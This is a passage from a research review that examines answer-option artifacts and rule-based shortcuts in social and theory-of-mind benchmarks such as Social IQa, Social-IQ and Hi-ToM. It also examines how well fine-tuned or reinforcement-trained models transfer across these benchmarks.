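Social-IQ is a different dataset from Social IQa. It has 6,090 questions about 1,015 videos of people interacting, and each question comes with four right and three wrong answers. In each test, a model has to pick the one right answer from either two or four options. In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) trained T5-small, a small model in Google's T5 family, on these options without the videos or the questions. It scored 100% in both formats.

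Guo and colleagues swapped answer options between questions in the development set to find out what T5-small had learned. They still gave the model only the options. When they replaced a right answer, they counted its replacement as correct.

| Change to the options | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, four options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers replaced by wrong answers to another question | 97.4% | 100.0% |
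| Wrong answers replaced by right answers to another question | 50.2% | 25.0% |
| Right answer replaced by a wrong answer to another question | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Right answer replaced by a right answer to another question | 97.3% | 100% |

In the last row, T5-small almost always chose the replacement, even though it was an answer to a different question. The model could evidently distinguish sentences written as right answers from those written as wrong ones, whatever the question was. When all the options were of the same kind, it did no better than chance.

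These results indicate that the fault lies in how the wrong answers differ from the right ones. To remove this cue, Guo and colleagues replaced every wrong answer with a right answer to another question, and called the resulting dataset DeSIQ. When they retrained T5-small on the new options alone, it scored about 50% with two options, which is roughly chance. With four options it scored about 34%, nine points above chance, so some cue may have survived. Social-IQ 2.0, a newer version of the original dataset with mostly new questions, has a similar fault. T5-small scored 63% from its four options alone before the same repair and 28% after.

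The repair resembles Social IQa's question-switching, except that Sap and colleagues always borrowed answers from the same situation and also kept some handwritten wrong answers. The different tone of the handwritten answers may account for part of BERT-large's 45.5% score.

Borrowing wrong options from other videos can let a model rule them out by topic. If the question is about a woman's speech, for example, a model can reject an option that mentions a dog. Guo and colleagues made one version of DeSIQ with wrong options from other videos and another with wrong options from the same video. Given the question, the video and two options, T5-small scored 76.7% on the first version and 66.0% on the second. Topic matching probably explains some of the difference. An options-only test would not detect this, because a model needs the question or the video to recognize that an option is off topic.

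### Shortcuts that use the whole story

Feng and colleagues show why a low score on a partial-input test doesn't prove that a dataset is sound. They worked with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each premise and each hypothesis, so that the two words together determined the answer. For example, A with B meant that the premise implied the hypothesis, while A with D meant neither. Each word appeared equally often with all three answers, so a model that saw only one sentence could learn nothing from its code word, but a model that saw both could get every item right without understanding either sentence.

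Something similar happens in real data. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, a model given only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. That solved 15% of the items that had seemed to require reading the premise. In one of them, the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy is crying. People in the training items were usually smiling at cameras, so "camera" and "crying" together suggested a contradiction.

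Social IQa could have shortcuts like this too. For example, BERT-large may have matched words in an option to words in the situation in the hotel item, which an options-only test cannot detect.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in eight theory-of-mind datasets. They became suspicious when a model they had trained on Hi-ToM did better on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%), although the extra nesting should make questions harder. For the audit, they gave a language model a small sample of solved items from each dataset and asked it to propose simple rules that might produce the answers. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other items. A rule $h$ counted as a shortcut if its accuracy $A(h)$ was far enough above the baseline $A_0$:

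$$A(h) - A_0 \geq 0.2$$

The baseline is either random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scores higher. The difference also had to be statistically significant.

A second check looked for word-level cues, such as the length of an option or the number of words it shares with the story. For each feature $Z$, Zhong and colleagues calculated what share of the uncertainty about $Y$, which records whether the option is correct, disappears once the feature is known:

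$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing the feature $Z$, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The numerator is the mutual information of $Z$ and $Y$. A score of 0 means the feature gives no information about $Y$, and 1 means it fully determines $Y$. Zhong and colleagues flagged a dataset if the average score over all features reached 0.15. If half the options were correct, a single yes/no feature would reach 0.15 by predicting correctly about 72% of the time. Because the check uses an average, it could miss one strong cue among several useless ones.

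Four of the eight datasets failed the audit: Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM, a newer collection of stories about rooms and containers.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Say where the object was when the outermost character left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For questions about rooms, name the only or most prominent room; otherwise name the last container mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | Name the last container if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first if it contains "beginning" | 75% |
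| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if their name appears in the relevant excerpt; on factual questions, reject the option containing "does not provide" | 86% of the questions covered |

If a Hi-ToM question asks where Carla thinks Ben thinks Anne thinks Sally will look for the marble, Carla is the outermost character, and the rule uses only where the marble was when she left. This gives the right answer if the other three were still in the room then, since Carla would assume that they had all seen what she saw. It gives the wrong answer if Sally had left earlier and Carla then watched someone move the marble, because Carla would know that Sally had missed the move. The rule gets 99% of third- and fourth-order questions right, so Hi-ToM must very rarely include questions where a missed move like this changes the answer. A high score on its hardest questions is therefore weak evidence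 that a model can handle nested beliefs.

The result for ToMi is less damaging than it looks. Its questions about where an object really is, or where it was at the beginning, check whether the model has followed the story, and the right way to answer them is to name the last or first container. The rule does show that a model can get a respectable average on ToMi without considering anyone's beliefs, which is a good reason to use the stricter story accuracy. The FANToM rule about names is also partly reasonable, because someone who takes part in a conversation usually knows what the others said in it.

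#### Are intention questions safer?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions a model can answer by tracking events, such as most belief questions, are especially prone to shortcuts. Questions about intentions were less prone to them. Of the four datasets that passed, OpenToM asks about characters' attitudes, ToMATO asks about intentions, desires and emotions in conversations, and MMToM and MuMA-ToM combine text with video.

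The difference may arise because the answer to a tracking question follows from a few events in the story, such as who left and what moved, so a short rule about those events will often produce it. No such rule gives Tracy's reason for pressing up against Austin. If so, short rules should work less well on Social IQa, where most of the questions concern motives, wants, feelings and character.

The evidence is thin, however. With only eight datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of question type from that of the datasets' other differences. OpenToM passed even though many of its questions are about where a character thinks an object is, so how its stories were written may matter as much as the type of question. The audit was also better at finding some shortcuts than others. A language model can easily describe a rule like "name the last container", but it would struggle to describe the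 many faint differences in wording that a fine-tuned model can pick up. Zhong and colleagues accept that they may have missed some shortcuts.

Asking about intentions may stop models from answering with rules about events, but it doesn't protect a benchmark from badly made wrong answers. Social-IQ asks about human behaviour and motives, yet its wrong answers were so poor that T5-small got every question right without reading any of them. Social IQa would pass a 20-point threshold, because BERT-large scored only 12 points above chance when it saw only the answer options. But those 12 points were more than a third of the model's total gain over chance.

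### A usable shortcut may go unused

The tests so far show what a model could do with a shortcut, but not that a model given the whole item relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the relevant information is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if all of it is available.

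Researchers tested whether models use the context in SNLI and a related dataset. They chose items that simple models could solve from one sentence or from individual words, then rewrote the context, called the premise, to change the right answer. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which made the hypothesis false, and the new one put her in the Sahara, which made it true. A model relying only on the hypothesis would give the same answer both times and get the new version wrong.

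A RoBERTa model trained on complete items got roughly three quarters of the 600 rewritten items right, so it was clearly reading the context, even though its training data was full of shortcuts. It had scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test. The drop may mean that the old cues still misled it on some items, or that the rewritten items were harder. On items where the correct answer changed from "neither" to "implied", it scored only 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning sign but isn't enough to tell whether a model ignores context.

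*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction and lists ways to test whether a model uses a cue. Researchers can write new examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, or use examples written by people whose writing habits the model hasn't learned. They can also move one cue and leave everything else unchanged, so that any change in the answer must be due to the cue.

*Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) reports the closest thing to such a test for Social IQa. It took a RoBERTa system trained on complete items and gave it the original options with a situation and question from an unrelated item. If the system had been choosing mainly by the options, it would still have picked the answers originally marked correct. It did so 72% of the time on PIQA, where chance is 50%, and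 40% of the time on Social IQa, where chance is 33%. The unrelated text may have drawn the system towards other options, so these results could understate how much the options matter in a normal item. Still, a model trained on complete Social IQa items seems to depend on the options only slightly.

Zhong and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the same thing. GPT-4o, tested zero-shot, scored more than ten points below the shortcut rules on the datasets that failed the audit, so it can't have been following those rules consistently. A model trained on such a dataset is more likely to learn them, because training rewards right answers and the rules often produce them. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues object much more to training on these datasets than to evaluating with them.

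### Working out the missing question

A strong model might also do well on partial input because it can reason about what is missing. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer position.

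They then tested three explanations. To check whether the models had memorised the test, they showed them the question with four identical copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the original letter could do well. None did much better than the baseline. Next they asked the models whether each option was correct, showing one at a time. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models were probably comparing them. Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options alone. On 43 ARC items, Llama 2 chose the right option this way and one of the options answered its guessed question. In 42% of these, the guessed question meant the same as the real one.

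More recent models are better at answering from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models this way, with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. Reasoning first significantly improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only a little.

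Balepur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found some poor strategies. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another, given a question about heat-producing reactions, correctly picked a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, but its stated reason was that the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

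But the models more often recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or inferred the question. When they tried to infer an ARC question and then answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its choice, but Balepur and colleagues checked for this in three ways and found no sign of it. They couldn't rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data, although none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

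Neither study included Social IQa, but its options can be just as informative. A model given only "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess" could infer that someone has spilled food and that a normal person would want to clean it up. That inference requires the same knowledge of people that the item is meant to test, so a right answer would hardly count as cheating. BERT-large probably did little of this in 2019. A current reasoning model could do a lot of it, and might well beat 45.5% on the options alone without having learned any of the crowdworkers' habits. To help tell whether a model is inferring the situation or relying on those habits, researchers could ask it to write down the missing situation and compare its answer with the real one.

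## Does training on one benchmark carry over to others?

A model trained on a benchmark may have learned to reason about people, or it may have learned patterns in how that benchmark's questions are written. Both would raise its score on new questions from the same source, so telling them apart requires questions from a different source. For example, crowdworkers wrote Social IQa's wrong answers, while a program generates ToMi's stories. Learning the crowdworkers' habits doesn't help a model on ToMi, but learning to reason about what people want and believe should.

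After a model is trained on one benchmark, its score on a second can understate or overstate its general social reasoning. The model may do badly only because the second benchmark asks for a list of names instead of a letter, or because it requires knowledge of household repairs. The model may also do well because both benchmarks allow the same shortcut.

What we learn also depends on the comparison. Comparing the model with one trained on the second benchmark shows how much worse it does for having trained on a different one, while comparing it with the same model before training shows whether the training helped at all.

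### Social IQa as practice for other tests

The earliest evidence was encouraging. Sap and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on Social IQa and then on another commonsense task. They compared it with a BERT-large fine-tuned only on the second task.

One of the tasks was COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), where the model reads a sentence and picks the likelier of two causes or effects. The others were two sets of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. If councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" are the councilmen. The original set, WSC, has 273 sentences. A later set, DPR, has 1,886 that are slightly easier for computers. The models were trained on part of DPR before being tested on either set.

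| Test | BERT-large, mean | With Social IQa first, mean | BERT-large, best run | With Social IQa first, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.0% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 83.4% |
| WSC | 65.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| DPR | 71.2% | 81.7% | 79.4% | 84.0% |

On COPA and DPR, the mean score rose about twice as much as the best run's score, so some of the benefit came from fewer training runs going badly. Bad runs are common when a large model has little training data, and COPA provides only 500 training questions.

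The social content of Social IQa seems to have mattered, not only the practice with many multiple-choice questions. When Sap and colleagues trained first on SWAG, a dataset of similar size that asks how a described scene continues, the model scored 76.2% on COPA, lower than with Social IQa.

Training on Social IQa first did help the model on other tasks, but this shows only limited transfer. COPA is also largely about the causes and effects of everyday events, and the model still trained on each new task before being tested on it. The gain in the other direction was smaller. Lourie and colleagues' 770-million-parameter T5 improved by only 1.7 points on Social IQa after training on five other commonsense datasets first. Social IQa has 33,410 training items of its own, so other datasets probably have less to add.

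### One model, five benchmarks

Kejriwal and Shen trained a publicly available RoBERTa system on one benchmark at a time and, without a second round of training, tested each version on the development sets of all five benchmarks. Besides HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, they used aNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses better explains them, and CycIC, a set of general questions such as which of five objects is usually the biggest.

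| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQa | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| (Random guessing) | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |

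Every version did best on the benchmark it had trained on. Kejriwal and Shen measure the drop as a performance loss, the share of the in-domain accuracy that disappears when the training data come from elsewhere:

$$PL = \frac{Acc_{\text{in-domain}} - Acc_{\text{out-of-domain}}}{Acc_{\text{in-domain}}}$$

For the version trained on aNLI and tested on Social IQa, this gives

$$PL = \frac{76.9 - 53.1}{76.9} \approx 0.31$$

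A loss of 31% sounds moderate, but the formula treats zero as the worst possible score, and a model that has learned nothing still gets a third of Social IQa's questions right. If we measure the loss against the gain over guessing instead, it is much larger:

$$\frac{76.9 - 53.1}{76.9 - 33.3} \approx 0.55$$

The same correction changes the result for PIQA, where Kejriwal and Shen were surprised that the models lost so little. The version trained on HellaSwag loses 7.5% by their formula, but it loses 22% of the gain over guessing.

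Even the remaining 45% on Social IQa may not come from transfer, because Kejriwal and Shen didn't test RoBERTa before training it on any of the five benchmarks. DeepMind's Gopher scored 50.2% on Social IQa with no such training, about the same as the four versions of RoBERTa trained on other benchmarks. The comparison is rough because Gopher is far larger than RoBERTa. But most of the four versions' score may come from pre-training, and they may have learned little from the other benchmarks beyond how to pick the most sensible option.

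Kejriwal and Shen conclude that the system is subject to dataset bias. They argue that differences in benchmark difficulty can't explain the losses, since the in-domain scores all lie between 75% and 84%, and neither can the number of options, since Social IQa has fewer options than HellaSwag but usually a higher loss. Dataset bias is a plausible explanation, but the benchmarks also require different knowledge. A model trained on PIQA learns how to get soap scum off a shower door, and we wouldn't expect that to help it work out why someone is excited about school.

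The Social IQa row fits this second explanation fairly well. Among versions not trained on the benchmark being tested, the one trained on Social IQa scored highest on aNLI and CycIC and a close second on HellaSwag. Training on Social IQa evidently helped on other benchmarks, although training on other datasets helped little on Social IQa.

#### Which questions the other models missed

Kejriwal and Shen also checked which Social IQa items each version got right. The version trained on Social IQa answered 1,503 of the 1,954 items correctly.

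| The four versions trained elsewhere | Items the Social IQa version got right | Items it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All four right | 297 | 33 |
| Some right | 1,043 | 296 |
| All four chose the same wrong answer | 66 | 55 |
| All four wrong, with different answers | 97 | 67 |

All four versions answered the same 330 items (17%) correctly. If their correct answers had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 7% (0.531 × 0.515 × 0.510 × 0.493). The versions were trained on quite different material, so the overlap probably comes from what RoBERTa had learned before this training, or from items that are easy for almost any model.

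The 163 items that only the Social IQa version got right are more informative about what its training added. In one of them, the question is why Aubrey gets gas and some snacks for the drive. The sensible answer is "have fuel", but all four other versions chose the same wrong option. One wrong option, "find a gas station to stop at", looks like a product of question-switching, because it would be a good answer to what Aubrey needed to do beforehand. Training on any of the other four benchmarks gives a model little practice at rejecting such options.

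This makes it hard to tell how much of the 24-point gap comes from reasoning and how much from habit. Checking whether an answer fits the question is part of understanding the question. But a model could also learn that Social IQa's wrong options often describe something that happened earlier, and avoid those options without reasoning about Aubrey.

### Training small models on false-belief stories

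More recent studies train chat models on theory-of-mind benchmarks, usually with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely, so nobody has to supply the reasoning. This method has greatly improved models' performance in mathematics, and Sarangi and Salam wanted to know whether it could also teach a general theory of mind.

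The study trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. There was one copy for each dataset, one for each pair and one for all three, seven in total, with 900 training items per dataset. None of the copies trained on OpenToM or on FANToM's list questions.

| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM, two-choice | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
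|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted to reason) | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 91.5% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2% | 24.0% | 81.2% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
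| All three | 81.1% | 92.0% | 81.2% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Each copy of the model improved by at least 20 points on the datasets it was trained on. On OpenToM, the best copy gained 2.6 points and the worst lost 2.3, and Sarangi and Salam found no significant improvement. Accuracy on OpenToM stayed flat throughout training while accuracy on the training datasets kept rising.

The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because training may have done little more than reverse a consistent mistake. The untrained model scored 27% on FANToM's false-belief questions, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two answers. It probably assumed characters knew things they had missed. The copy trained only on ExploreToM made this mistake even more often and scored 14.5%.

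Despite the 91.5% on the two-choice questions, the average score on the list questions did not rise. The FANToM-trained copy's score for listing who could answer a question fell from 48.0% to 38.3%, while its score for listing who had access to a piece of information rose from 38.0% to 43.4%. Both scores changed even more, in the same directions, for the copy trained on all three datasets. If training had given the model a better picture of who knew what, both scores should have risen.

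#### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

Sarangi and Salam also trained copies on particular orders of Hi-ToM question, from a single belief up to four nested ones.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
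| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The untrained model mostly does worse as the nesting gets deeper, as people would. The copy trained on first- to third-order questions does better as the nesting gets deeper, and it does best on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data.

Most of this is probably due to the shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found in Hi-ToM. A model using this shortcut only has to find where the object was when the outermost character left, no matter how many other characters the question names.

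The rule can't be the whole explanation, though. It scores 95% on Hi-ToM overall, so it must work for most of the simpler questions, but the trained copy got only 73.3% of the first-order ones right. Sarangi and Salam suggest that the patterns in the templates become more predictive at higher orders. The model may have learned a rougher rule that fits long, nested questions best. This would also explain why the copy trained only on fourth-order questions lost 31 points on first-order ones, even though someone who can work out what Carla thinks Ben thinks Anne thinks should have no trouble saying what Carla thinks.

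### Transfer through a shared shortcut

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, seem to have got better transfer with much the same training data. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions of up to third order and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. They used reinforcement learning for some models. For others they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce only the right answer. They then tested the models on ToMi, which was not in the training data.

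| Parameters | ToMi before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.1% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| 3 billion | 47.8% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 7 billion | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |

These are gains of 19 to 48 points on an unseen dataset, but ToMi's generated stories closely resemble Hi-ToM's. Zhong and colleagues scored 75% on ToMi with simple rules that ignore beliefs. A model that had learned to find the right container from exits and moves in Hi-ToM could do the same in ToMi.

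Other results from the same experiments make this explanation more likely. After training on 3,200 examples, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 23.8% to 85.8% on unseen fourth-order questions. GPT-4o scored 46.2% without training. It is hard to believe that such a small model learned to reason about four levels of nested beliefs from so few examples.

Lu and colleagues also found that in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the written reasoning shrank as accuracy rose, which they call reasoning collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled. The smallest models often just repeated the answer or imitated the prompt.

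One of the larger models does seem to have learned to track beliefs. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini fourth-order questions along with the reasoning that a 7-billion-parameter model with a longer context window had written for them, minus its final sentence. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%, so the reasoning must have contained much of what it needed to answer. With reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini reached only 55.8%.

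Yet supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't train explicit reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning on the benchmarks. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states. Supervised fine-tuning also reduced the models' scores on school mathematics to nearly zero. Reinforcement learning left those scores roughly unchanged, so whatever the models learned from it about false beliefs didn't help them reason in general.

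### Does better training data help?

Zhong and colleagues think the training data explains much of the poor transfer between benchmarks. They first trained models on ExploreToM, one of the datasets that failed their shortcut audit. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ExploreToM score rose from 62.0% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the training method, while its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%. Sarangi and Salam found a similar drop in Hi-ToM score after training on ExploreToM, from 44.4% to 37.1%.

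They then trained on the four datasets that had passed. For the transfer test, they trained only on OpenToM, one of the four, and tested on ToMATO, which had also passed, and on ExploreToM.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

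Only reinforcement learning improved scores on both of the other benchmarks, ToMATO and ExploreToM. It raised the OpenToM score by 43 points but the ToMATO score by just 2.9, barely more than a 2.6-point change on OpenToM that Sarangi and Salam didn't consider significant. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is larger but harder to interpret, because two simple rules about rooms and containers are enough to score 87% on that benchmark. OpenToM also has many questions about where objects are, so practice with containers alone could have raised the ExploreToM score.

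The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sarangi and Salam trained only on datasets that later failed the audit, and found no measurable gain on OpenToM. Zhong and colleagues trained on roughly three times as many examples, from a dataset that passed, and found a small gain on the cleaner of their two targets.

Their evidence is stronger for transfer within a dataset. After training only on OpenToM's first-order questions, the model answered 74.3% of the second-order questions correctly with reinforcement learning and 65.3% with supervised fine-tuning, up from 45.7% before training. When GPT-5 rewrote the stories to take place in hospitals, museums and airports instead of households, the model's score fell by about one point with reinforcement learning and about seven with supervised fine-tuning.

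Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-5 to write counterfactual versions of the stories. Each version reverses the right answer with as small a change as possible, such as "like" to "dislike". A model that relies on the surrounding details would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

| Model | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, counterfactual | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
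| Untrained | 45.0% | 46.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

We can work out from these scores how often a model must have changed its answer correctly. If it got 89.1% of the originals and 81.2% of the counterfactuals right, it was right on both versions of at least 70.3% of the stories, since the two scores add up to 170.3%. As a share of the originals it got right, that is

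$$\frac{0.891 + 0.812 - 1}{0.891} \approx 0.79$$

The equivalent minimum for supervised fine-tuning is 0.59. The model trained with reinforcement learning therefore responded to the detail that mattered in most stories. But these stories came from the datasets it had trained on, so the result only shows how it handled familiar material.

#### A wider test that includes Social IQa

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely in *Social-R1*. They wrote 800 difficult questions, called ToMBench-Hard, about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal language. They used 700 of them to train Qwen3-8B, a newer open model that can reason before answering. They rewarded one version only for right answers, and the full version also for concise reasoning that goes from the clues in the story to what the characters think and want. They used six other benchmarks as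 out-of-distribution tests.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Trained for right answers | Trained with all rewards | o3, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 82.9% |
| SimpleToM | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% | 76.4% |
| EmoBench | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| MotiveBench | 68.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 94.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% | 70.3% |
| TactfulToM | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% | 68.6% |

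This is the best evidence so far that what a small model learns in training can carry over to other benchmarks. The benchmarks cover emotions, motives and white lies as well as moved objects, so a single shortcut is unlikely to explain all the gains. Rewarding only correct answers produced most of the gains, which suggests that the training questions mattered more than the extra rewards.

Two of the larger gains may overstate how much social reasoning improved. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 79.3% on MotiveBench with its reasoning switched off, so more than half of its gain there only recovered accuracy that the model lost by reasoning. The other gain was on SimpleToM, which tests whether a model uses what a character knows to predict what the character will do. GPT-5's score on SimpleToM rose from 73.6% to 99.2% without any training when the prompt reminded it of the character's mental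 state. Training may have taught Qwen3-8B to generate the same reminder itself, which is useful but much narrower than a new ability to understand people.

Scores on Social IQa rose by only 0.25 points, or about five items if Wu and colleagues used the development set. The ceiling may be part of the reason, since people scored only 84% to 87% on samples of Social IQa, but o3 scored 82.9%, so an 8-billion-parameter model still had room to improve. A more likely explanation is that Social IQa mainly requires knowledge of what people usually want and feel. Training on 700 questions about hidden information and mistaken beliefs gives a model practice in reasoning from that knowledge but can't add much to it.

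Training methods are improving faster than the tests of transfer. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short if-then rule before answering, such as "if the barista believes the pitcher holds oat milk, the barista will use it for the latte." Qwen models trained this way averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. But the models were tested on held-out items from the same four benchmarks used in training, and Oh and colleagues caution that the results may not generalize to more natural settings. The training reward also doesn't check whether a rule is true or whether the model used it.

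### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments trained a small model on hundreds or thousands of similar items, often several times over. A general model such as GPT-5 is trained on far more varied material, so it should be much less likely to learn patterns specific to one dataset. Its training data may include some of these benchmarks, but they would be a tiny part of it. The failures Sarangi and Salam reported therefore don't show that a large general model lacks a theory of mind.

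Size also changes what a model learns from the same data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning collapsed in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer but not at 7 billion. Zhong and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model did as well as a 7-billion one on ExploreToM, where a simple rule is enough to answer the questions, but six points worse on OpenToM after reinforcement learning. Seven billion parameters is small by current standards, so we can't tell from these results how the trend continues in larger models.

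If a model with half a billion parameters can reach 86% on fourth-order questions after training on 3,200 examples, then the same score from a larger model doesn't prove that it can follow four nested beliefs. The larger model may still have reached that score by proper reasoning, but we would need other evidence to know.

For large models, the closest equivalent of a transfer test is to compare their scores on several benchmarks they weren't specially trained for. Wu and colleagues report Social IQa scores of 82.9% for o3, 82.7% for GPT-5 and 80.6% for DeepSeek-R1, all reasoning models from 2025. Like GPT-4, these models score close to UNICORN without its fine-tuning, as expected on the ability view, but their training data may have included the public items and answers.

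The same models' scores vary much more across other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 90.9% on MotiveBench but 46.7% on TactfulToM, a benchmark about white lies. If the tests are equally hard, a single general skill should produce more similar scores. Part of the gap comes from how the model was prompted, though, since asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its TactfulToM score to 65.5%.

A larger model can also answer one kind of question perfectly and still fail to apply that knowledge to another. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, by giving it an answered example from a different kind of scenario before each SimpleToM question. The model then correctly answered every question about a character's mental state, but only 73.4% of those about what the character would do and 42.2% of those that asked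 it to judge the character's behaviour.

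## Do models answer different questions about one situation consistently?

Someone who understands a situation can answer many questions about it. If Mary picks up a sealed can of mouldy chips, a reader can tell what she knows, what she will do at the checkout and whether she deserves blame for it. The most direct way to test for question-specific reasoning is to keep the story the same and change only the question.

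### Answers that fit a different question

The first hint of inconsistency came from BERT-large's mistakes on Social IQa. In one item, Aubrey is older and stronger than Alex but loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and the question is how Alex would feel. BERT-large chose "ashamed", which describes Aubrey, instead of "boastful". In another item, it chose "arrive at a hotel" for someone who was already checking in. Both answers fit the situation, but the first is about the wrong person and the second is about the wrong time.

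Sap and colleagues blamed word matching for these mistakes, but even a model that guessed would often make them, because question-switching puts answers to other questions among the options. To show that BERT-large confuses people or times, we would need to know that it chose these answers more often than other wrong ones, and we can't learn that from a few examples.

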